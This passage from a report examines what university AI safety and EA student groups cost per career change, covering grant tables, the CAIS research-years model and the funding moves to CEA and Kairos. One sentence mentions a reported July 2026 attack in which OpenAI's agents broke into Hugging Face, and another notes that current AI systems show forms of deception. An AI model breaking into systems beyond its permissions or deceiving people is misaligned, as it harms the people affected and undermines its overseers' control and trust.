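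| Recipient | Date | Amount | What it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBAI | probably March 2023 | $387,741 | Courses and outreach, including the Harvard and MIT groups |
| CBAI | November 2023 | $550,000 | Education and outreach for Harvard students |
| CBAI | December 2023 | $612,470 | Running costs and office of the MIT group |
| CBAI | October 2024 | $1,170,000 | Running costs of both groups |
| CBAI | – | $78,000 | Workshop for organisers of AI groups |
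| Arcadia Impact | probably November 2022 | $445,000 | EA groups at London universities |
| Arcadia Impact | November 2023 | $405,254 | EA and AI safety groups at four London universities, and a coworking space |
| Arcadia Impact | – | about $1,635,580 | Office space and groups in London |
| Kairos | October 2024 | $886,285 | Advice, workshops, residencies and mentoring for AI safety groups |
| Kairos | June 2025 | $195,000 | General support |
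| Kuhan Jeyapragasan | – | $250,000 | EA groups' expenses and organisers' pay |

With the organisers' fellowship, these grants come to about $13.4 million. The total leaves out CEA's spending on EA groups and any grants missing from this list, which makes it too low as a measure of what donors spent on student groups. But it also includes money spent on other things. For example, the London grants paid for an office, and attributing its full cost to four student groups would make them look more expensive than they were.

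The Boston grants give the best guess at what a large group costs. The first four in the table total $2.72 million, which is about $450,000 a year for each of the two groups if the money covered three years, or about $340,000 if it covered four. These figures are too high in that the first grant also covered CBAI's other programmes, but they leave out the fellowships that organisers at Harvard and MIT received.

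This exercise may be harder to repeat in a few years. Open Philanthropy handed most AI safety groups over to Kairos in 2025, and a new group now gets $500 to start and then a budget that its organisers draft with a mentor. Kairos arranged for groups without their own legal entity to receive the money on a spending-capped card through another nonprofit, BERI. This saves students trouble with tax and bank accounts, but their groups will no longer appear separately in the funder's list of grants.

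In 2026 Kairos announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. The money will pay for student groups, SPAR, workshops, a new incubator, a database of candidates and a staff that Kairos expects to reach 18 by the end of the year. Kairos has not published the groups' share. Groups' own budgets also leave out the cost of central support. A programme manager on $140,000 to $195,000, the range Kairos advertises for jobs outside the most expensive cities, adds roughly $3,000 to $4,000 a year to the cost of each group if she looks after 50 of them.

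### The hours nobody pays for

The largest missing cost is probably the organisers' time. Undergraduates who run AI safety groups with Kairos's support are unpaid. If twelve of the Harvard and MIT organisers of late 2022 each worked ten hours a week for a 30-week academic year, they put in 3,600 hours, close to two full-time jobs. At $25 an hour, their time would have cost $90,000.

An hourly wage may be the wrong way to value an organiser's time, because the field loses a paper if she would otherwise have worked on one about AI safety, but nothing if she would have worked in a café. Grant totals don't include the time of organisers, or of the researchers who come to retreats and answer students' questions.

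No funder appears to have published a cost per career change for student groups. Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving gave over $150 million in 2025 across all its capacity-building work. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, she writes that she has no rigorous method for comparing such work with research or policy work.

The closest thing to a published price comes from a test Open Philanthropy set its advisers in 2020. It asked whether they would give up a one-off $150,000 donation to keep a particular person from being barred from the field. An adviser who said yes in effect valued that person's staying at $150,000 or more. Open Philanthropy used the test to choose survey respondents, not to judge grants, but it still gives a rough idea of what a promising career was worth to the funder, and so of how much it might reasonably have paid to bring one about.

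### An invented group

Suppose a group spends $350,000 a year and 15 of its members enter the field. The budget is close to the lower estimate for Harvard and MIT, and the number of entrants is the same as Georgia Tech's count of placements, so the example combines one kind of group's money with another's results. The cost per career change then depends on the counterfactual share:

| Counterfactual share | Career changes caused | Cost of each |
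|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | about $233,000 |
| 30% | 4.5 | about $78,000 |
| 60% | 9 | about $39,000 |

At the funder's old price of $150,000 per career change, this group is a bad investment in the first row and a good one in the other two. It breaks even at a share of about 16%, since $350,000 divided by $150,000 is 2.3 career changes, or about 16% of 15. BlueDot's comparison of plans with careers gave a share of 19%, and Arb's search for publications gave 38%. At those shares, the group would cost about $123,000 and $61,000 per career change. Both are below $150,000, though the first is not far below.

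The calculation assumes that all 15 entrants are as good as the people the funder's advisers had in mind. It also accepts the count of 15 without adjustment. If only eight took jobs lasting a year or more, and the other seven left after a summer fellowship, the cost at a 30% share rises from $78,000 to $146,000. Including $90,000 for the organisers' time would instead raise it to $98,000. Each adjustment is smaller than the difference between the first and second rows.

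Timing can also distort the result, particularly for a growing group. If the people who enter the field this year joined the group three years ago, when it spent $100,000, dividing this year's $350,000 by their number makes the group look more than three times as expensive as it was. A shrinking group can look less expensive than it was, because its current spending is divided among people it recruited when it spent more. A fair calculation would divide each year's spending by the number of people who joined that year and later entered the field.

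The table leaves out people who would have entered the field anyway but did so sooner because of the group. If the counterfactual share is 30%, they make up 10.5 of the 15 entrants. If they each gained half a year on average, and only the next three years count, the group adds 13.5 years of work through career changes and about five through speed-ups. The cost is then about $19,000 per year of work gained, compared with $26,000 when speed-ups are left out.

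### AI Safety Camp, BlueDot and Kairos

Holton and Yagudin put a price on the researchers that AI Safety Camp produced. The camp's organisers had proposed spending between $60,000 and $300,000 a year. Arb assumed 100 participants a year, since the camp had grown from 32 in its fourth edition to 130 in its ninth, and applied its estimate that the camp converts 5-10% of them:

| Yearly budget | If 10 of 100 convert | If 5 of 100 convert |
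|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 each | $12,000 each |
| $300,000 | $30,000 each | $60,000 each |

Arb's summary quotes the middle of this range, $12,000-30,000. The result depends more on the budget, which varies by a factor of five, than on the conversion rate, which varies by a factor of two. Arb assumed 100 participants at both budgets, so in this calculation the extra $240,000 produces no additional career changes. If the conversion rate were 3.2%, the lower bound from Arb's search, the range would be about $19,000-93,000.

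The camp's figures are lower than most of those for the invented group, mainly because it costs little to run, at $600 to $3,000 per participant. The camps Arb studied all ran online, with no office, dinners or weekends away. Their participants had also already decided to spend several weeks on a research project, whereas a group that starts with first-year undergraduates has more to do before they become researchers. The camp's alumni later raised roughly $600,000 in outside grants for follow-on projects, which Arb counted as a sign of success. That money may also have helped some of them become researchers, in which case the true cost per researcher is higher than the camp's figures.

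Arb compared the result with what the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker, pays to support people already pursuing these careers. The fund pays an average of about $53,000 for a year of training and about $80,000 for a year of an AI safety researcher's work. Holton concluded that producing new researchers was probably more valuable than giving established ones more money, but said this depends on whether the field is short of researchers or of funds.

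His argument depends on who pays the new researcher afterwards. If a company or a government does, the donor who paid for the career change gets the later research for free. Otherwise the donor has to fund the research too. For the invented group at a 30% share, the career change costs $78,000, and funding the researcher at $80,000 a year for ten years brings the total to $878,000, of which the group accounts for 9%. A donor facing that total should care less about whether the group costs $40,000 or $80,000 per career change than about whether it wants to fund another researcher for ten years.

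BlueDot Impact published a cost of roughly £440 per student for its 2022 course, but does not appear to have calculated a cost per career change. The 342 students cost about £150,000 in total, and BlueDot credited the course with 20 career changes, so each cost about £7,500, or $9,600 at the exchange rate of Arcadia's 2023 grant. If the course also caused career changes for a quarter of the 85 people BlueDot counted as sped up, the cost per change falls by about half.

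Jamie Bernardi, one of the two people who ran that course, has since doubted that anyone can do this calculation. He wrote in 2024 that people take a course because they are already interested, and so "you'll never know the counterfactual". Thomas-Walters quotes him in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* and argues that faster entry and entry that would not otherwise have happened are both worth money but need different evidence. A comparison with rejected applicants may show more than he expects, but he is right that a course cannot learn the counterfactual from its own participants alone.

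CBAI also received $350,000 in May 2025 for a summer research fellowship for up to 15 people, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2025). The invented example happens to use the same numbers, but these 15 are participants, and nobody yet knows how many will enter the field. The grant comes to at least about $23,000 per place, which helps in estimating how much is spent on a student after they leave a group.

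| Programme | Cost | What the money bought |
|---|---|---|
| Invented student group | $39,000-233,000 | One person in paid AI safety work who would not otherwise be there |
| AI Safety Camp, by Arb's estimate | $6,000-60,000 | One person who first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, and plausibly because of it |
| BlueDot's 2022 course | about $9,600 | One person in roughly full-time AI safety work who had no such plan before |
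| CBAI's summer fellowship | about $23,000 | One participant |
| Training grants from the Long-Term Future Fund | about $53,000 | One year of training |

The table does not show which programme deserves funding, because successive programmes on the same path depend on each other. The outcomes also differ between rows, since Arb looked for publications and BlueDot looked for people working on AI safety.

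Kairos has the outcomes needed for a similar figure but has not published its spending. Dividing its two grants in the table above, $1.08 million in total, by the roughly 80 people it found in full-time roles gives $13,500 each. That is too low, because many of the 80 probably came through SPAR, which almost certainly had other funding. The figure also counts all 80 as career changes. Kairos believes that a large fraction of them are mostly due to its work, because its programmes reach people early, many of the 80 had taken part in no other programme, and it surveys participants before and after. The second reason is weaker than it seems, because people who had only used Kairos's programmes might otherwise have found another one, or got a job without any.

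Kairos's spending for the next two years is public, but its outcomes aren't yet. If all $50 million went to career changes at $100,000 each, Kairos would need 500 of them. The fair number is lower because the new incubator and the database have other purposes. Kairos will still need several times the 80 entrants it has found so far to keep its cost per career change in the hypothetical group's range.

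### The Center for AI Safety's research years

The most elaborate attempt to price a student group dates from July 2023. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, commissioned models of several programmes, and *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* gives the results for four:

- the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for selected high-school students
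- MLSS, a summer course in machine-learning safety that CAIS itself had run and since dropped
- research stipends for undergraduates
- a student group at a top university, modelled on those at Harvard, MIT and Stanford but not identical to any of them.

The model does not count careers. It measures a programme by the research that its participants go on to produce, in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time research (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) that meets all of these conditions:

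- a research scientist does it, and she is of average ability for the machine-learning research community
- she works on something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make systems withstand inputs designed to fool them
- she works at the peak of her productivity, in the present, and stays in the profession.

Work that falls short of a condition counts for less than one QARY per year, and work that exceeds it counts for more. An hour of a professor's research counts as ten hours of a scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or a doctoral student's as a tenth of one. For each participant, the model adds the research up over 60 years:

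QARYs per participant = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt

Scientist-equivalence is the weight for a type of researcher multiplied by the chance that someone becomes one. The model calculates it with and without the programme, and the difference is the programme's benefit. Dividing that benefit by the cost in millions of dollars gives the programme's cost-effectiveness.

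A simple example shows the mechanics. A programme spends $200,000 on 10 undergraduates, who will graduate in two years and could then work for 58 years. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. With the programme, those who do so work on adversarial robustness, and without it they work on something that CAIS considers to have little bearing on safety, with a relevance of zero. All the other factors are set to one. Each student is then worth 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs with the programme and none without it. Ten students yield 11.6 QARYs for $200,000, which is 58 per $1 million. (The two 58s are a coincidence.)

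In this example, a person's chance of becoming a researcher is 2% with or without the programme, so the whole benefit comes from researchers choosing a different topic. In the earlier calculations, a career change meant moving from an ordinary job into the field. In the full model, a programme can also raise the chance of a research career, but the change of topic remains an important part of the benefit.

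### From 180 research years to 50

The model builds up its estimate for each programme in four stages. For the student group, the budget is $350,000, of which $68,000 is fixed and the rest grows with the number of students:

| Stage | Student group, QARYs | Student group, per $1M | Undergraduate stipends, per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cost and number of students | 180 | 520 | 560 |
| Chances of a research career, by type of researcher | 170 | 470 | 2,600 |
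| Ability and relevance of the research | 980 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
| Productivity, leaving AI, and time discount | 50 | 140 | 340 |

The first stage keeps the simple example's 1.16 QARYs per student, so 180 QARYs implies about 155 students, at a little over $2,000 each. These are only the students new to the group that year, about a third of those with meaningful contact with it. The second stage replaces the flat 2% with separate chances of pursuing safety work seriously, entering a leading doctoral programme and getting a research post, with and without the group. This barely changes the group's figure but raises the stipends' figure almost fivefold. Stipend recipients already have a research opportunity arranged, and the model assumes that the money makes a research career considerably more likely.

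At the third stage the group's total rises almost sixfold. Most of the increase comes from its members moving to topics that CAIS rates as far more relevant than adversarial robustness, so every later year of their research counts for more. Students' ability contributes little, because the model assumes it is about average for the group's undergraduates and about one and a half times average for its doctoral students.

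The last stage cuts the group's total by a factor of about 20, and the totals for MLSS and the stipends by about 50. A large part of the fall comes from the model's 20% discount for each year that research lies in the future. In the simple example, the discount alone reduces a 58-year career that starts in two years to the equivalent of 2.9 years of research today. It reduces a career that starts in eight years, after a degree and a doctorate, to about nine months. The group's total falls by less than the stipends' because some of its members are already doctoral students and will do their research soon.

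The argument for 20% is that research fields often grow exponentially at first. A researcher who joins a field of three people can influence its direction far more than one who joins when it has 300. On this reasoning, if interpretability had started a year earlier, it might now have 20% more researchers. The model's designers also consider 30% plausible, and note that expecting advanced AI sooner would support a higher figure. Others hold that the most useful safety work will need more advanced models to study, which would make later research more valuable. The designers accept part of this but reply that current systems already show forms of deception and that work on benchmarks should carry over to later systems.

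The student group's ranking is unusually sensitive to the discount rate. It comes first of the four programmes at very high rates and joint last at very low ones. The other three keep roughly the same order whatever the rate, because they all produce researchers at about the same time.

An average scientist who starts in two years and spends her whole career on adversarial robustness is worth about 2.9 QARYs after the discount, ignoring changes in productivity and the chance that she leaves. The 50 QARYs therefore equal about 17 such careers, at $20,000 each. If her topic is ten times as relevant, they equal fewer than two careers, at about $200,000 each. So the same model output could mean that the group is cheap or expensive per career, depending on a judgement about which research matters.

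The model's weakest input is the judgement of which research is relevant. Its designers say that two plausible views on this can change a programme's final result by a factor of a thousand. They also raised and lowered each of the less contentious inputs considerably, such as job prospects and labour costs. Only one of these changes, to the gap in value between scientists and other researchers, moved any programme's cost-effectiveness by a factor of three or more. That programme was the student group, probably because its total depends on what a doctoral student's work is worth.

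### Guesses, baselines and unanswered questions

The designers based their numbers on surveys of people who run such programmes and on the views of CAIS staff. They describe most of the assumptions as second-hand guesses made "following a short moment of thought", then adjusted until they fitted together. Atlas's organisers were too busy to discuss the assumptions about their programme. The designers say the models should support decisions, not determine them, and that a programme with a low score may still belong in a portfolio. The estimates did not favour CAIS's own course, MLSS, which came out at 19 QARYs per $1 million, far below the student group.

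To judge whether 140 QARYs per $1 million was good, the model included two baselines in which a funder pays a researcher directly:

| Use of the money | Cost | QARYs | Per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Research scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

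In the model, one scientist produces 84 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) in a single year. A commenter worked out most of the reason, and one of the designers confirmed it. The model assumes that the scientist is ten times as able as the average and works on trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model), which CAIS rates as ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying these factors gives 100 QARYs, and discounting within the year, with a small allowance for productivity, brings the total down to 84. The same two factors apply to the doctoral student, but her hours count for a tenth as much, she works at about half her eventual productivity, and the discount applies over five years.

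Which option is more cost-effective depends on the assumption that the scientist has an ability of ten and the student group's undergraduates an ability of about one. If the funder could find only average scientists, the baseline would fall to about 17 QARYs per $1 million, and the group would be more than eight times as cost-effective. The two break even when the scientist is about 8.5 times as able as average. Some funders may be able to pick such people reliably, but they could presumably also use that skill to pick student groups and their members. The model includes the benefit of that skill only for the scientist.

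Another reader, who tried to follow the code, reported that every ability setting in the published parameter files was set to 1, and asked where the factor of ten came from. A third asked which inputs rested on evidence from the programmes and which on the opinions of CAIS staff, how the model arrived at its ability figures, and whether CAIS had changed its spending because of the results. Nobody has replied to either commenter, and CAIS does not appear to have published a later version.

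The model also counts only technical researchers. Georgia Tech's most prominent success, the student who became chief of staff at METR, would score zero QARYs, as would every member who went into policy. That was a defensible simplification in 2023, when CAIS wanted to compare ways of producing research. In April 2026 Kairos argued that the field's biggest gap was now in generalists, people who can start and run projects, rather than in researchers. Kairos runs a programme for generalists, so it isn't neutral. But if it is right, much of a student group's most valuable work may be in careers to which the only detailed cost model assigns no value.

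## What funders concluded and did

The funders of student groups have had no published cost per career change, so they have relied on their own surveys, grantee reports and judgement. Between 2022 and 2026 they repeatedly changed who handles the money and what it can pay for. They consistently maintained that the groups were valuable, but changed their minds about paying the undergraduates who run them.

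### The EA Infrastructure Fund withdraws

In summer 2022 the EA Infrastructure Fund announced, in *The EAIF is discontinuing most university group funding*, that it would stop taking applications from groups that could apply to Open Philanthropy's new University Organizer Fellowship. The fund, which pays for projects that support the EA movement, had been short of staff for months. Its managers also thought student organisers influenced the movement's culture so much that a funder with more time for strategy should choose them.

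The fund's managers expected Open Philanthropy to be stricter. It was accepting about 68% of applicants, while the fund had accepted just under 85% of university groups. They thought the stricter bar was probably right, but admitted they had thought little about university groups and were partly deferring to Open Philanthropy. Two people they thanked for comments on the announcement, Asya Bergal and Eli Rose, worked at Open Philanthropy.

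If the two funders had seen the same applicants, about 17 in every 100 would have met the fund's standard but not Open Philanthropy's. Following up on such groups would have shown whether the fund's lower standard wasted money, but nobody appears to have done so.

The managers acknowledged that their decision made errors more likely to be correlated. With more decisions made in one place, a misjudgement by Open Philanthropy would affect more groups at once.

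### EA groups move to CEA

Open Philanthropy had high hopes for organising as a career when it launched the fellowship. At the same time, it announced the Century Fellowship, which offered more than $100,000 a year for two years, partly to support exceptionally strong full-time organisers.

In December 2024, Open Philanthropy announced that from January 2025 it would take no new applications from EA groups and, for different reasons, would offer no new stipends to undergraduate organisers of any group (Rose 2024, *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*).

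CEA, which had funded EA groups before 2022, resumed funding them. Rose explained that making small grants to student groups well takes a lot of staff time, and that CEA already mentored organisers and ran retreats for them, so it knew more about each group. He called Open Philanthropy an okay but not excellent home for the programme. Good Ventures also wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies, though Rose wrote that it was not leaving this area.

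The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had long been an Open Philanthropy grantee, so the transfer changed who judged applications more than it changed the source of the money. Open Philanthropy had let groups spend their expense money flexibly, whereas CEA sets amounts for particular items. CEA's *Group Support Grants* lists default grants from $400 a year for a small group to $9,000 for a large one.

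The move also left EA groups more exposed to interruptions at CEA. Jemima (2025), in *Important announcement for groups*, told organisers that CEA would pay out nothing in June and July 2025 while it became an independent legal entity. CEA expected this to mainly hurt groups whose terms begin around then, such as those in Australia, South Africa and Brazil.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was meanwhile giving extra help to its ten pilot groups because their universities produce many influential leaders, thinkers and philanthropists, according to its *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program*. That is a reason to expect each student a group influences to have a large effect, but it isn't evidence that groups at these universities influence more students.

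Joris Pijpers, who ran the university groups team, commented that he thought most of the talented people CEA would like to reach were not at these few institutions, and that he felt sad that so few people had such outsized opportunities. He still thought it was right to put some extra effort into these institutions, now that support for other groups was in place. He estimated that the ten groups took about 20% of his team's time and broad support at least 30%.

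### The end of pay for undergraduates

Rose described the decision on stipends as difficult. Open Philanthropy had surveyed organisers it funded and found that stipends, on average, substantively increased their motivation, their hours and how effective they thought they were. A few could not have organised without the money. But organisers also reported that other students often took a mildly to moderately negative view of the payments, and some organisers were reluctant to mention them.

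Open Philanthropy also noted that student groups in other fields rarely pay undergraduates. Rose concluded that organisers who already had to explain unusual ideas about AI or charity should not also have to defend being paid. Open Philanthropy kept paying for food, retreats and sometimes offices, which Rose thought were better value. In January 2025 he clarified that graduate students could still get stipends for running groups outside EA, because paying them is less unusual and their time is generally worth more.

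The survey gives little support to either side. Rose published no figures, and all the respondents had received Open Philanthropy's money, which gave them a reason to speak well of it. The survey left out students who avoided a group because its leaders were paid. It also measured effort, so it cannot show whether paid organisers brought more people into the field.

Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, objected that Open Philanthropy was making less cost-effective grants in order to look frugal. He said organisers would now have to explain that paying them made sense by the club's own principles, but that the funder had given way because people found it odd. He thought this would damage the groups' reputation more in the long run. Another commenter pointed out that Habryka was not a neutral observer, because Good Ventures appeared to have stopped funding Lightcone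 and the two were in conflict.

Zach Stein-Perlman replied that the argument was circular. Open Philanthropy had counted the effect on reputation as one of the costs, and if stipends drive students away, ending them can be the cost-effective choice. Separately, a commenter called David T argued that paid organisers may work more than volunteers without being worth the money.

How many extra hours a funder gets by paying an organiser depends on how much the student would have worked unpaid. Before the change, undergraduates in the United States typically got $21-27 an hour. At $24 an hour, ten hours a week over a 30-week academic year cost $7,200. If the student would have worked eight hours a week unpaid, the money buys 60 extra hours at $120 each. If the student would otherwise have had to take another job and give up organising, it buys all 300 hours at $24 each.

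On these invented numbers, a stipend for someone who needs it is five times as cost-effective as one for someone who doesn't. Another commenter, Jason, had proposed much the same policy for reasons of fairness. He wanted an exception for students with financial need, with pay capped at normal campus wages. Organising helps people get jobs in the movement, he argued, so leaving it unpaid favours those with family money.

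Organisers raised the same concern with CEA. One, who was running a group alone, wrote that an Open Philanthropy grant was the most important thing that had let her set it up, and that without it she would probably have had to find a job. She feared that organising would become an activity for the financially privileged. Someone guessed in reply that few applicants had asked for stipends because of hardship. Another commenter thought hardship was the wrong threshold, because paid work is normal for students, and cited a 2024 survey in which 56% of full-time British undergraduates had jobs, averaging 14.5 hours a week. They added that unpaid committee work is normal too, but usually takes two to five hours a week and is shared among several people.

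None of these commenters could say how many organisers needed the money. Open Philanthropy had the applications but did not publish a number. Pijpers said his team would look into it.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (2024) said that pay for part-time organisers could be valuable, but that it lacked the capacity to offer it and shared some of Open Philanthropy's concerns. It hoped to publish more on the question by summer 2025. Its group grants still cannot pay for anyone's time. After the changes, organisers could get the following from these funders:

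| | Before 2025 | From 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Expenses of EA groups | Open Philanthropy or CEA | CEA |
| Expenses of AI safety groups | Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy, then Kairos |
| Pay for undergraduate organisers | $21-27 an hour | None |
| Pay for graduate organisers of EA groups | $25-32 an hour | None |
| Pay for graduate organisers of AI safety groups | $25-32 an hour | The same from Open Philanthropy, then stipends for some from Kairos |

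Students who already had grants generally kept them until the end of the academic year, so autumn 2025 was the first term in which most groups had no paid undergraduates. CEA's counts of introductory fellowship graduates and highly engaged members still rose in 2025. This is some evidence that groups did not collapse without stipends, but not that stipends were useless, because CEA was also supporting more groups and had increased its help to some of them.

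### AI safety groups move to Kairos

In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed the rest of its university group programme and handed most AI safety groups to Kairos. It explained that organisers had benefited from more active support than it could offer, and that Kairos had a strong team and a record of mentoring them. It also repeated its view that student groups and their organisers were doing extremely impactful work. The previous December, it had known of no clear candidate to take over the funding.

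According to *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, Kairos would fund groups at similar levels to Open Philanthropy, with a similar bar for acceptance, and experienced organisers could apply for money without taking a mentor. Under Open Philanthropy, groups commonly asked for $2,000 to $10,000 a year in expenses, so paying two undergraduates at the old hourly rate would have cost more than all of a typical group's other expenses.

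Kairos (2026) plans to use part of its $50 million from Coefficient Giving to pay regional organisers who each look after many groups, to start groups at more top universities, and to arrange for organisers to spend time with other groups. Much of the new money will therefore pay professionals who support students, and undergraduate organisers will remain unpaid.

Kairos attributes the expansion to how quickly promising students now enter the field. It also reports that applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, though many of the additional applications were weaker. Applicants often said that recent events had prompted them to apply, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model or the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

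That surge makes groups easier to fill but may weaken the case that they lead students into AI safety careers. If students are learning about AI safety from the news, fewer of them need a group to introduce them to it, and a larger share of those who enter the field through a group would have done so anyway. Groups could still help interested students find mentors and jobs. Kairos calls short in-person workshops the best way it knows to get people who have already heard of AI safety to switch to working on it full-time.

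One reader warned Kairos that it was taking on too many new projects and that its measures of success were unclear. Kairos had grown from three staff in January to 12.

### Bergal's present view and the case for direct work

Bergal, whose team at Coefficient Giving gave away over $150 million in 2025, still rates groups highly. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, she calls university groups and workshops for young people "extremely neglected relative to their historic impact". She says this while encouraging people to work at Kairos, so it is about a shortage of staff as much as of money. Her claim also relies on past impact, and elsewhere in the post she warns against assuming that what influenced people from 2020 to 2022 works as well today.

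She argues more broadly that someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to join the field almost doubles their own lifetime impact. She thinks many recent hires at AI safety organisations, including Redwood, METR and Anthropic's safety teams, could found or help lead capacity-building organisations and would do more good there. When she put this to Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, he said he didn't know how many of them had the ability, but that those who did should strongly consider it.

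The doubling assumes that the friend would not have joined anyway. Suppose a researcher gives up a year to support student groups, and three people enter the field with her help. At BlueDot's counterfactual share of 19%, she has caused about 0.6 career changes. If AI safety work matters for the next 20 years and the entrants start a year from now, the field gains about 11 years of work for the one she gave up. If the work matters for only the next three years, the field gains about one year, roughly what she would have contributed by staying in research.

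Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about whether short AI timelines weaken the case for early-stage recruitment. One expected that perhaps half of the people who start working on AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems' research ability, and favored already giving less priority to the earliest stages of recruitment. Another replied that little of the field's impact comes from research, and that people who explain the risks or work on policy would still be useful. The first commenter accepted that the argument was much weaker for policy and communications. Bergal answered that short timelines are mainly an argument against work with high-school students, because some university students do useful work within a year of getting involved.

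The more serious objection was that recruitment may make AI more dangerous. Some people who enter through AI safety programmes go on to build more capable systems, and one commenter argued that if the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic counts as a result of earlier capacity-building, then capacity-building has probably done more harm than good. Bergal replied that anyone who counts the labs should also count the movement that worries about catastrophic risks, and that the world would be worse off with neither. Habryka had made a similar argument, but he thought net harm was quite plausible. He also expected some capacity-building to be very good and some very bad, depending largely on whether it steers people towards jobs that reward building more powerful AI.

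A commenter from MATS said that about eight of its alumni work in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role. No student group has published a similar ratio. This matters because MAIA lists OpenAI and Anthropic among its members' destinations without saying what those members do there.

### Who has done the evaluating

Nearly all the evidence on student groups comes from organisations that fund them, run them or would benefit from a good result:

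| Evidence | Who produced it | Connection to the result |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2023 surveys of people in the field | Open Philanthropy | Made grants to many of the groups and programmes that respondents named |
| Survey on stipends | Open Philanthropy | Paid the respondents' stipends |
| Counts of highly engaged members | CEA | Supports the groups, whose organisers supply the numbers |
| Count of people in full-time roles | Kairos | Runs the programmes |
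| Cost model of a student group | Center for AI Safety | Had run one of the programmes compared |

Rose also cited "more recent impact evaluation work" to justify Open Philanthropy's confidence in 2024, but Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published that work. Bergal says she cannot share the written answers to the 2023 survey.

A funder has good reasons to evaluate its own grants, since it can reach people who would ignore a stranger's questionnaire and would lose money by getting the answer wrong. Open Philanthropy also published findings unflattering to its grantees, such as the small share of credit that went to groups and platforms as a category. But the same team chose the grants, recruited the respondents, sorted their answers and decided what to release, so a mistaken view of who matters in the field could affect every step.

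The transfers to CEA and Kairos have not added an independent evaluator, because Coefficient Giving funds both. Kairos thanks the funder for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its new plans. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million for AI safety in 2025, while Longview Philanthropy, another large funder, gave $60 million. Evaluators who know the field well will often have worked for a Coefficient Giving grantee or hope to.

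The closest thing to an outside review is Thomas-Walters's study of talent programmes, which did not measure what any student group achieved. Arb's assessment of AI Safety Camp did not cover student groups.

Open Philanthropy offered to share a fuller version of the 2020 results on request, but nobody appears to have published an independent analysis of it in the five years since.
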